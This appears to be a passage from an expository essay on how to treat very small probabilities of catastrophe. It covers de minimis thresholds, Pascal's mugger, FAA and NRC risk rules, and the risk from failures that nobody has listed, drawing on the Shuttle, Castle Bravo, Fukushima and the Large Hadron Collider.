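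Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replied that people can use ordinary expected utility to break ties. That answers the objection for his version, which ignores the same circumstances for every option. As Kosonen points out, it doesn't work for the simple rule, which ignores unlikely outcomes separately for each option. For example, suppose a red ball and a blue ball each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of being drawn. One ticket pays $1,000,000 for red and $1,000,001 for blue, and another pays $999,999 for either. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the simple rule ignores both prizes on the first ticket but counts the single prize on the second, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Under this rule the first ticket is worth nothing and the second about $100, so there is no tie to break, even though the first ticket always pays more when either ball is drawn.

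The other two objections are that some abnormal risks are cheap to prevent and that some of the worst risks are the most abnormal. Early Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks, may cause no clear symptoms and can do serious harm. Extreme radon levels are both more abnormal and more dangerous than moderate ones, so the rule might exclude the most dangerous levels.

Smith answered that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone booking a holiday may reasonably ignore Lyme disease if they have no symptoms and no known tick bite, but a bite would change that. A high radon level would need special explanation if the building materials had passed a thorough radioactivity test, but not if the only evidence were that such materials usually release little radon. He accepts that his rule allows people to ignore some extremely severe possibilities, and thinks it should. For example, if the route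 to one of two shops passes some diplomatic buildings, a shopper who takes it has a slightly higher chance of crashing into an envoy's car, stopping a crucial negotiation and so starting a nuclear war. Someone who counted this possibility might choose the other shop even if it were farther away and more expensive.

These replies seem to work for groceries and holidays, where everyone knows what normally happens. With a new technology, people may disagree about what normally happens. Davis and his opponents would have disagreed about how abnormal it would be for an altered strain of *E. coli* to spread outside the laboratory, for the same reasons they disagreed about its probability.

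### When a threshold is safe

A threshold can still be a useful, effort-saving rule of thumb, provided someone checks the total risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson seem to overestimate how hard that is. A regulator doesn't always need to analyse every present and future chemical, because the sum of the separate risks gives a rough upper limit, which may be enough. For example, a regulator could decide that all the chemicals in drinking water may together add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to a person's cancer risk. If there will never be more than 200 of them, the regulator can ignore any chemical with a risk below 1 in 20 million and be sure of staying within the limit, as long as the chemicals don't make each other more dangerous.

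According to the National Academies chapter, the US Food and Drug Administration already uses strict criteria for individual food additives because their risks could accumulate. Proposed thresholds for radiation are typically higher because it has far fewer sources.

Ignoring risks below a probability threshold is justified only if there is a believable limit on the number of risks, and it also depends on how each risk is described. If a company can register one chemical as ten, the threshold has to apply to the ten together. If nobody can count the ways a technology could fail, there may be no such limit, and the threshold would then lose its justification.

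Whether a small risk should be ignored also depends on the cost of removing it. Lundgren and Stefánsson credit Mumpower's 1986 analysis of de minimis rules with the observation that, if very small risks are much more expensive to remove than larger ones, ignoring them may lead to the same choices as a full comparison of costs and benefits. They also credit it with the observation that a small risk is sometimes cheap to remove, and then ignoring it is a mistake. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that giving a possibility a probability of zero distorts other choices too, since a person who does this won't accept any bet on it. For example, a householder who treats fire as impossible while cooking dinner should not also turn down free fire insurance.

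None of this helps with Pascal's mugger, because the total probability of his threat is still tiny. The threat matters because the harm would be so large. Parfit's advice not to ignore a small chance that could affect a very large number of people seems right for reactors, but it also seems to require taking the mugger seriously. Monton's advice has the opposite problem, because following it seems to mean ignoring reactor risks along with the mugger. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a principle that rules out projects to protect the distant future without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

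The chance of a fatal accident on a single car trip in 1978 was one in 3.5 million. This is far below the thresholds Buffon and Condorcet proposed, so drivers could have ignored the risk on every trip under either one. Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, drivers would have to count the risk, but a mugger's threat with a one in a billion chance of being real would count too. A threshold of 1 in 100 million would give the expected answers, which are to count the driving risk and ignore the mugger. Smith suggests using judgements about such cases to set the threshold, but one chosen to fit the judgements people already have can't do much to settle a case they disagree about.

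Many warnings about catastrophe don't depend on this puzzle. Ord's total of 1 in 6 for existential risk this century includes 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but they would have to be hundreds of times too high for the risks to fall below even Buffon's threshold. The puzzle does matter for deciding what one person should do about such a risk, since the chance that a single person's efforts prevent a catastrophe may be extremely small. Kosonen replies that people can act together, like the operators of the asteroid defences, and that a large group may have a real chance of making a difference.

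For a danger that really has a one in a billion probability and almost unlimited stakes, every known approach has a serious drawback. Maximising expected value with no limit on utility favours paying the mugger, and a precautionary rule that looks only at the worst case could do the same. Limiting how good or bad an outcome can count as being would stop the threats from growing forever, but additional deaths would hardly matter beyond some point. Kosonen concludes that any solution must give up some principle of rationality that most people find compelling.

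## How do aviation and nuclear safety rules treat many unlikely failures?

Airliners and nuclear reactors can each fail in thousands of ways, nearly all of them very unlikely. Regulators in both industries let engineers ignore some of these failures, much as a de minimis threshold would, but they derived their cut-offs from the total risk. They also require some protections regardless of the calculated probability of failure.

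### Where "one in a billion" comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the designs of American airliners. It looks at failure conditions, which are dangerous states of the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. Many different faults can lead to the same condition. The worse the effects of a condition, the less likely it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, sets these approximate limits:

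| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the chance of a severe accident, from all causes, at about 1 in 1 million per flight hour. They estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They therefore concluded that the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions in Concorde's systems should be no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

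Checking a design against that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = \frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) uses a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, so by Vincent's account the target of one per 10 million was meant to improve on the record.

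European regulators wrote in older guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, that they had assumed the figure of 100 conditions "arbitrarily". If the true number is 100 or fewer, the total risk stays within the target however much the conditions overlap, but with 300 conditions, all at the limit, it could be three times too high.

The regulators counted conditions rather than causes, which helps because engineers could never list every sequence of faults that might bring down an airliner. Vincent notes that only a few conditions of the whole aircraft are catastrophic, such as an unrecoverable loss of control. The FAA also tells manufacturers to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that lead to a condition before comparing the total with the limit, so a manufacturer can't exploit the disjunction problem by listing the causes separately.

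The limit looks less strict for a large fleet. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 80,000 hours, the fleet flies 400 million hours in all. Over that time, a single condition exactly at the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of occurring at least once, and a hundred such conditions would cause about 40 catastrophes. One contributor to *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, called one in a billion a "legacy number" and suggested that it might be 10 to 100 times too permissive for modern fleets. Ladkin (2024) pointed out there that neither the catastrophic conditions nor the basic layout of large airliners had changed since engineers explained the figure in 1982.

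The FAA says that the limits are not targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service. The assumption of 100 conditions began as a guess, but decades of flying have given people some reason to trust the rules built on it.

### Why a low probability is not enough

Under the FAA's binding rule, which the agency revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a catastrophe is rarer than one in a billion, it must still assume that any one part will fail on any given flight, however reliable the part is, and show that the aircraft would survive.

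Applying this rule takes much less knowledge than estimating a probability. If an engineer points out that a broken valve would make the aircraft uncontrollable, the manufacturer normally has to change the design, even if the valve will almost certainly never break.

The FAA lets manufacturers disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would say it wouldn't happen, but they may not use a probability calculation to show this.

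The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of a very small probability. The FAA warns that data on how often components fail are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate such small probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures. The result can be far too low if a shared cause, such as leaking fluid or a small fire, can produce several failures at once, as it was for the hospital generators.

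For this reason, the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If the same maintenance mistake could disable two pumps, they may count as one pump.

An average probability can also obscure the risk from hidden faults. In an FAA example, seven combinations of faults can each cause the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion for a flight of two and a half hours, or just under one in a billion per hour, which meets the overall limit. The design still breaks the rules because one of the faults can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, by which time there is a 4 in 1,000 chance that it is present, and the limit for such faults is 1 in 1,000. While that fault is present and unnoticed, the aircraft may be one further failure from disaster.

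The FAA introduced this limit in 2024, after accidents and incidents caused partly by poor control of hidden faults. The agency acknowledged that its earlier rules had let it approve an aircraft in which one hidden fault and one further failure could be catastrophic. It also says that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough if experience shows that the condition can occur.

### Safety equipment without a scenario

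The FAA's treatment of emergency evacuations most directly answers the demand for a specific scenario. Manufacturers normally identify the ways equipment could fail, estimate the probabilities and compare them with the limits. The FAA found that this couldn't be done for emergency lighting and the equipment that helps passengers get down from the exits, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out its probability. The agency "has not been able to define appropriate scenarios" for the analysis.

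The FAA exempted the equipment from the probability analysis without concluding that it was unnecessary. It instead required particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. Emergency lights are a general safeguard because passengers need to find the exits in the dark whether the aircraft has caught fire or run off a runway.

The rules treat brakes similarly. A single brake failure might be harmless on a long dry runway and deadly on a short wet one, and the FAA considers the circumstances too varied to determine how often each outcome would occur. A separate rule therefore limits the effect of a single failure, which must not more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop under braking.

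These exceptions are narrower than they may look, because people already knew that airliners sometimes need evacuating and had a good idea of what would help. They lacked only a probability for each kind of evacuation. Critics of a new technology may also not know which equipment would help. Still, the exceptions show that a safety regulator can reasonably require protection without first identifying a likely accident, at least when the protection works across many accidents and its cost is tolerable.

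### How nuclear analysts drop a hazard

Nuclear engineers can add up risks across a whole plant more easily, because a reactor has one main outcome to avoid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines core damage frequency as the sum of the frequencies of all accidents in which the reactor core loses the water covering it and heats up until severe fuel damage is likely. The AP1000, a recent Westinghouse design, has an estimated core damage frequency of 2.2 per million years. Earthquakes account for 0.9 of this, fire for 0.7, failures inside the plant for 0.4 and flooding for 0.2.

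Analysts can't model every conceivable hazard in detail, so they screen some out. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), they start with a wide survey of natural and human-caused hazards. They may then drop a hazard from detailed analysis if a deliberately pessimistic calculation shows that it would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. They must also walk around the site to confirm their assumptions.

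Like the aviation limit, the screening limit of 1 in a million a year makes sense only in relation to a total. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the highest at which the NRC still accepts certain voluntary changes to a plant. The limit is 1% of that frequency. But for a plant with much lower risk, the NRC wants analysts to adjust the limit to the plant's own baseline. If accidents that start inside the plant would damage the core about once in a million years, keeping the 1% share lowers the limit to about 1 in 100 million a year.

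The NRC states this adjustment in a single sentence, without arguing for it at length. It says the wide survey is meant to keep analysts from accidentally leaving out a significant part of the risk, which a fixed limit could cause them to do. For example, under the old test, analysts could leave out a hazard that would damage the core 0.9 times per million years. That hardly matters at a plant with a total of 100 per million years, but at an AP1000 the hazard would equal about 40% of the plant's estimated total, and three such hazards would more than double it.

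### Seventeen sizes of meteorite

Fiely and colleagues illustrate the stricter limit with meteorites. They divide meteorites into 17 size classes and estimate how often each class hits the Earth. For each class, they calculate how close an impact must be to expose the plant to 100 mph winds, then multiply the frequency by the share of the Earth's surface within that distance of the plant. For example, a meteorite 25 to 50 metres across hits about once every 115 years and causes damage up to 24 kilometres away, so it should damage any given site about once in 32 million years.

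| Diameter | Damaging impacts per billion years at one site |
|---|---|
| 25 to 50 m | 31.0 |
| 3 to 10 m | 9.3 |
| Over 1,500 m | 7.9 |
| 100 to 200 m | 5.1 |
| 50 to 75 m | 3.9 |
| The other 12 classes together | 8.7 |
| **All 17 classes** | **65.9** |

The stricter limit of 1 in 100 million a year is 10 per billion years. Sixteen of the 17 classes fall below it when taken one at a time. Even without the largest contributor, though, those sixteen add up to about 35, and the total for all the classes is more than six times the limit. (The paper gives the total as 6.15 × 10⁻⁸ a year, but its own rows add up to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸.)

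If analysts screened each size class separately, they would have only one left to analyse, and they could drop that one too by dividing it into four equally likely classes. Fiely and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the total with the limit.

The figures are rough. They are based on the assumption that every damaging impact would damage the core, although the authors think new reactors can probably withstand winds stronger than 100 mph. But the figure for the largest meteorites includes only impacts within 1,350 kilometres, which the authors acknowledge may be too optimistic because an object that size could cause a catastrophe across the planet. If impacts anywhere on Earth were included, that class alone would contribute about 700 per billion years.

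### The industry's complaint

All five authors work for Westinghouse, so the paper gives an industry view. They complain that making a reactor safer has made its paperwork harder. A meteorite is no more likely to hit a new plant than an old one, yet engineers at the new plant have to study it in much more detail. The authors say this takes a lot of technical effort and doesn't measurably benefit public health and safety. Solar flares and enormous volcanic eruptions cause the same difficulty.

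They suggest three remedies. The first is to base the screening limit on the plant's risk from all hazards, rather than only from failures that start inside it. For the AP1000, this would raise the limit to about 20 per billion years, but the rough meteorite total would still exceed it. The second is to stop refining estimates for events that no reactor design could survive and that would devastate the surrounding area anyway. The third is to drop events that would devastate a continent or the whole world, such as the impact of a meteorite more than 1.5 kilometres across.

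The paper's argument about events of that size is reasonable. A damaged reactor would add little to the harm from an impact that had already killed much of the world's population, and studying the impact in more detail wouldn't help anyone design a better reactor. But removing the largest class still leaves about 58 per billion years, which the paper acknowledges is well over the limit. More than half of that comes from meteorites 25 to 50 metres across, which would do mostly local damage, so the strength of the plant could make a real difference.

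The NRC's guidance on fires inside a plant suggests an easier solution. When analysts drop an area of the plant from detailed study because its estimated fire risk is small, they still add its rough contribution to the plant's total. They could do the same with meteorites. Adding 66 per billion years to the AP1000's total of about 2,200 raises it by 3%. This seems to answer much of the complaint, because including a rough estimate saves most of the effort without treating the hazard as zero. Rough estimates would no longer be good enough if there were dozens of such hazards, but analysts would notice this as the total grew.

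### Protection in layers

Nuclear plants also rely on defence in depth, a series of protections, each designed to work even if the earlier ones fail. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the core, and a containment building is meant to keep radioactive material from escaping if the core is damaged. Emergency plans also provide for evacuating people. The NRC considers the reliability of such barriers separately from the estimated likelihood of core damage, so a low estimate doesn't by itself make the containment building unnecessary.

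The containment building can hold radioactive material whatever made the core overheat, whether a broken pipe, a fire, an operator's mistake or a sequence of events that nobody had predicted. The FAA's principles for aircraft design serve a similar purpose. They include backup systems, physical separation between systems, and safety margins "to allow for any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions." The agency says that designers usually need at least two of these principles.

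Layers help much less against something that defeats several at once. The NRC notes that an earthquake can disable many backup components together, and it has analysts consider accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment building. A meteorite striking nearby could destroy every barrier at the site. Engineers therefore still need specific scenarios to find weaknesses the layers share, just as crash testers needed the small overlap crash.

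### Without failure rates or an agreed total

A new technology may have no data to put into these calculations. Suppose a country agreed to accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that the technology would cause a catastrophe, and assumed that there were at most 100 ways for this to happen. Each way could then have at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance a year. To estimate the frequency of an event that nobody has seen, Fiely and colleagues divide half an event by the number of years of observation. Four centuries without an extreme solar flare give 1 in 800 a year. Ten years without a catastrophe from the technology would give 1 in 20, which is 50,000 times the 1 in 1,000,000 limit. The formula is crude and ignores what people know about how the technology works, but a short record without catastrophes can't show that the limit has been met.

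The country might not agree on a total either. British regulators could start from the accident rate of existing aircraft because Concorde, though unusual, was still an aircraft. Similarly, Vincent reported in 2021 that European regulators planned to extend the one-in-a-billion limit to some electric air taxis. A technology unlike anything before it may have no such starting point, and people who disagree about its benefits will probably disagree about how much risk to accept.

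Some of this reasoning can be done without numbers. Scientists working with altered bacteria in the 1970s could have asked whether one torn glove or one careless worker was enough to start an epidemic. If so, they could have added a second, independent protection, such as using a strain too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and checked whether one mistake would defeat both. They would have needed a possible path to an epidemic and some understanding of cause and effect, but no estimate of how often gloves tear.

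Aircraft manufacturers have to find the dangerous failure conditions in their own designs and show that they have dealt with them. Passengers don't have to show first that a particular crash scenario is likely. This division of labour also seems sensible for other technologies whose developers know far more about them than the people they might harm, although someone else needs to check the work of a company that has a reason to find no problems.

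When a manufacturer has no good data on a new system, the FAA advises building extra caution into the analysis or the design and relaxing it as experience accumulates. For example, a manufacturer might inspect the system often at first and less often after years without trouble. Like Davis's reliance on accumulated experience, this works only if early failures are small enough to correct.

Expert judgement may also be harder to find for new technologies. The FAA can exclude absurd failures by asking what any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude, because thousands of people have spent their careers designing, flying and repairing aircraft. There was no such settled judgement in the recombinant DNA dispute, because nobody yet had decades of experience with the altered organisms.

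## How much risk lies in failures that nobody has listed?

Adding up failure paths gives only the risk from the paths on the list. Engineers call their doubt about what the list leaves out "completeness uncertainty". In a few cases, people estimated a risk in advance and later learned how far off they were, which gives some idea of how large the missing part can be.

### The Shuttle before and after

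The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart during its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

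A second Shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003 on its way back to Earth. That made two losses in 113 flights, according to *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*. The fleet flew another 22 missions safely before it retired, for a final record of two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers were right, and about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right.

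Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later recalculated the risk of those missions in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, using what it had learned over 30 years. A report on collectSPACE, a space history website, put the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. Orr (2015), in an analysis of errors in the Shuttle's software, cites NASA's study for a slightly lower figure of 1 in 12 on the first flight. He also reports that NASA put the risk of a software error during ascent that killed the crew despite the ejection seats at 1 in 600. That risk alone is more than 160 times the managers' figure for everything that could go wrong.

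If the odds of 1 in 9 and 1 in 10 are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without losing a Shuttle. Those safe flights were mostly luck, though they must have looked like evidence for the managers' view.

Unlisted failures don't explain the whole gap between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the designers had not foreseen that the O-rings would erode, but the erosion had a long history before the accident. Engineers had noticed it, and managers launched anyway. A piece of insulating foam fatally damaged Columbia's wing, and foam had already come off on earlier flights. A better list at the start would have helped, but the people in charge also gave too little weight to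 the problems found later.

### A reaction that nobody included

The Castle Bravo test is a purer example of a failure that nobody had listed. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

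The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on neutrons splitting lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. They treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as nearly inert. But the very energetic neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing extra tritium and releasing more neutrons.

Nobody could have found this mistake by checking the arithmetic. The calculation may have been correct for a bomb in which lithium-7 does nothing. A safety margin would have helped even people who had never thought of lithium-7, but only if it had covered a yield two and a half times the predicted one.

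### What nuclear risk analyses leave out

NRC staff and their co-authors have written guidance on this problem for users of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method of adding up a reactor's possible accidents. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes risks that analysts know they have left out from risks that nobody has recognised. Analysts may knowingly omit a risk because they lack an agreed way to model it, as with ageing equipment or the effects of how a company is organised, or because they think it too small to be worth the effort.

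When an analysis leaves out a known risk, a plant's owner can extend the analysis or make a bounding calculation, which shows that even the worst credible outcome would hardly change the result. Neither is possible for a risk that nobody has thought of. Drouin and colleagues say that other methods, such as safety margins, deal with such risks. They refer readers to their chapter on how the NRC reviews an application, but that chapter's review of completeness covers only omissions that someone has identified.

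The word "credible" has a similar limit. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. In February 1954, the month before the Castle Bravo test, the relevant experts would presumably have said that a 15-megaton yield was not credible.

Respected nuclear studies have omitted or barely covered whole categories of accident. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, give two examples. The first comprehensive study of reactor risk, which the NRC published in 1975, only briefly discussed a fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Analysts later developed detailed fire models, and fire now accounts for almost a third of the AP1000's estimated core damage frequency. In 1990, a French study found that reactors running at low power or shut down could,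 under some conditions, have about as high a risk of core damage as reactors at full power. In those conditions, an analysis of full power alone would miss about half the total risk of core damage.

Estimates for the failures that were listed have proved more accurate. The NRC compared the failure rates that analysts had assumed for selected components with their performance in real plants, and found general agreement. Experts had even overestimated how often some accidents would begin. This suggests that an analyst judging how wrong a total might be should worry less about whether a pump fails 1% or 2% of the time than about failures the model omits.

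### Was Fukushima on the list?

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in 2011, critics complained that risk analyses had not predicted it. Siu and colleagues replied that such analyses don't make predictions. An analysis of two dice shows that seven is the most likely total, but that doesn't mean the next roll will be a seven. They added that nobody should expect an analysis to reproduce an accident's exact chain of events, because each scenario in it represents a group of similar ones.

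This is a reasonable reply, but it makes it hard to say which accidents were on the list. Analysts had known for decades that a widespread loss of electrical power could damage a reactor, which is what happened at Fukushima. Described that way, the accident was on somebody's list. But if the description has to include a tsunami that disables several neighbouring reactors together, an analysis of one reactor at a time would not have included it. Any count of how often accidents follow unlisted paths therefore depends on how closely a listed scenario must match the accident.

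Comparing total frequencies avoids this problem. Siu and colleagues collected several estimates of how often core damage occurs, based on the world's accident record. These ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor per year. Recent analyses of 61 American reactors averaged about 1 in 20,000, so the estimates from the record are between 2 and 40 times higher. One of them is 1 in 2,500, about eight times the average from the analyses. If unlisted failures explained that whole difference, they would make up seven eighths of the risk.

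Unlisted failures almost certainly don't explain the whole gap between the worldwide accident record and the risk analyses. Siu and colleagues object that the worldwide figures treat all reactors as interchangeable, although Chernobyl was very different from an American plant, and that owners have made many improvements since the early accidents. The United States alone has had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years with the type of reactor it now uses. If the true risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17%. So the American record fits the analyses reasonably well, though it would fit a risk several times higher even better.

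Analysts often report that a plant's risk could be several times higher or lower than their best estimate. Siu and colleagues point out that these ranges usually reflect only uncertainty about the numbers in the model. Analysts typically don't quantify completeness uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the model leaves out.

### Counting the kinds of accident seen once

If an industry has had enough accidents, they contain a clue about the kinds that haven't happened yet. Suppose there have been 60 accidents, and investigators have sorted them by kind. Twelve of the accidents are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next accident will be of a completely new kind is then about 12 in 60, or 20%. In general, if there have been $n$ accidents and $f_1$ kinds have occurred exactly once,

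$$P(\text{next accident is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had worked with him on breaking German codes during the Second World War.

The method works because a report picked at random from the 60 can stand in for the next accident. Twelve of the 60 reports are the only example of their kind, so the one picked has a 20% chance of describing something that the other 59 don't. If future accidents come from the same mixture of causes as past ones, the 61st should have about the same chance of being new.

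Software testers can use this on a much larger scale. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a testing tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches what the program does. He compared the program's different behaviours to species that a biologist finds in a forest. Suppose a tester has tried a million inputs, and 50 behaviours have each appeared once. The next input then has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a new behaviour. Triggering a bug that no input has triggered before would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of that is no higher. (This applies only to inputs generated in the same way. An attacker looking for a bug may do much better.)

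The estimate measures the share of future accidents that will be of a new kind, not how often accidents happen or how bad the new ones will be. It also depends on how investigators categorize accidents. If they treat every accident as unique, the estimate is always 100%. A sensible rule might be to put two accidents in the same category if the same precaution would have prevented both.

The method breaks down when there are only a handful of accidents. One of the lists that Siu and colleagues discuss has six cases of core damage, at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. If the three Fukushima reactors count as separate accidents of the same kind, the other three accidents are each the only one of their kind, and the estimate is 50%. But a single tsunami struck all three reactors, so it makes more sense to count them as one accident. That leaves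 four accidents, all of different kinds, and the estimate rises to 100%. The two Shuttle losses also give 100%. These figures show little more than that few serious accidents so far have been of a kind seen before.

For a technology with no accidents, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Near misses may supply some of the missing data. The NRC has a programme that examines events at working plants that could have led to a serious accident. An industry with hundreds of such events could sort and count them. The result would be useful to the extent that catastrophes begin in the same ways as near misses.

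### The chance that the argument is wrong

Without a record, a very low estimate of risk depends entirely on an argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), looked at what happens when the argument might be mistaken. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the possibility that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

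A safety report usually gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 reports of this quality contains a serious mistake, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

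By this formula, a Shuttle manager who was 90% sure of the 1 in 100,000 figure, and thought the risk would be 1 in 100 if that figure was wrong, should have put the total risk at about 1 in 1,000.

The weak point is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A bridge will probably stand even if an engineer made a mistake in proving that it would. In the example above, if the chance of catastrophe given a mistake were one in a million instead of one in 100, the total would be only about two in a billion. So the formula doesn't prove that a danger is large. But someone who relies on "one in a billion" also needs a view about how dangerous the technology would be if the experts were wrong, and the report may not help them form one.

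Ord and his co-authors divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. The designers of Castle Bravo understood nuclear physics well, but they left a reaction out of their model. A second argument that rests on different assumptions can therefore be far more useful than another check of the first. But a mistake in any assumption the two share can invalidate both, just as contaminated fuel disabled the hospital generators.

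### Evidence that covers unlisted paths

Some evidence can limit the total risk without a list of the ways a technology could fail. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it might create tiny black holes or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists who reviewed its safety pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. They estimated that these collisions were already equivalent to running the collider's entire research programme about 100,000 times. If such collisions could destroy a planet in any way, including one that nobody had imagined, the Earth would probably have been destroyed already.

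The cosmic-ray argument has a possible loophole. Whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth, while the collider smashes beams together head-on and might leave something slow enough to stay. The physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop much faster objects and have survived the same bombardment. This reply relies on more theory than the original argument, so there are more places it could be wrong. Ord and his co-authors, who used the collider as their main example, did not claim it was dangerous, but they thought the safety report should not be treated as final.

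Humanity's survival puts a similar limit on natural hazards. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant yearly chance $r$ of wiping it out, the chance of surviving that long would be about

$$e^{-200{,}000\,r}$$

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving the past 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. This limit covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and any undiscovered natural danger that has been present all along.

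Humanity's record of survival may understate the risk, because nobody would be around to study it if humans had died out. Fossils of other mammals help because people can study the species that disappeared as well as those that survived. A typical mammal species seems to last about a million years, which also suggests a low yearly risk.

New technologies usually lack a limit of this kind because they didn't exist during the long safe period. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years but have spliced genes for only about fifty. If a technology has existed for 30 years without a catastrophe, the same test at the 10% level rules out only yearly risks above about 7.7%, and even that assumes people used it as widely in the early years as they do now.

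Something similar to a new technology may still have occurred in nature. Bacteria were exchanging genes long before biologists learned how, so a defender of recombinant DNA research could argue that many of the combinations that worried people had already occurred without causing a catastrophe. This is reassuring about combinations likely to arise in nature, but less so about a strain that someone deliberately equips with a toxin gene and grows by the litre. The argument is harder to apply to a machine more capable than humans, which has no obvious natural counterpart.

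### Can the unknown part be any size?

A sceptic may object that the probability entered for "unknown failures" can be whatever its author wants. An opponent of a technology can write 10%, an enthusiast can write one in a billion, and nobody can refute either of them because neither has named a mechanism. The number then seems to rest only on the fact that unknown failures are possible.

This is a real problem, but leaving out the entry for unlisted failures sets their risk at zero, and the history of reactor fires suggests that zero is too low. People also seem more likely to underestimate this risk than to overestimate it, as they did with "all other problems" in the fault-tree experiment.

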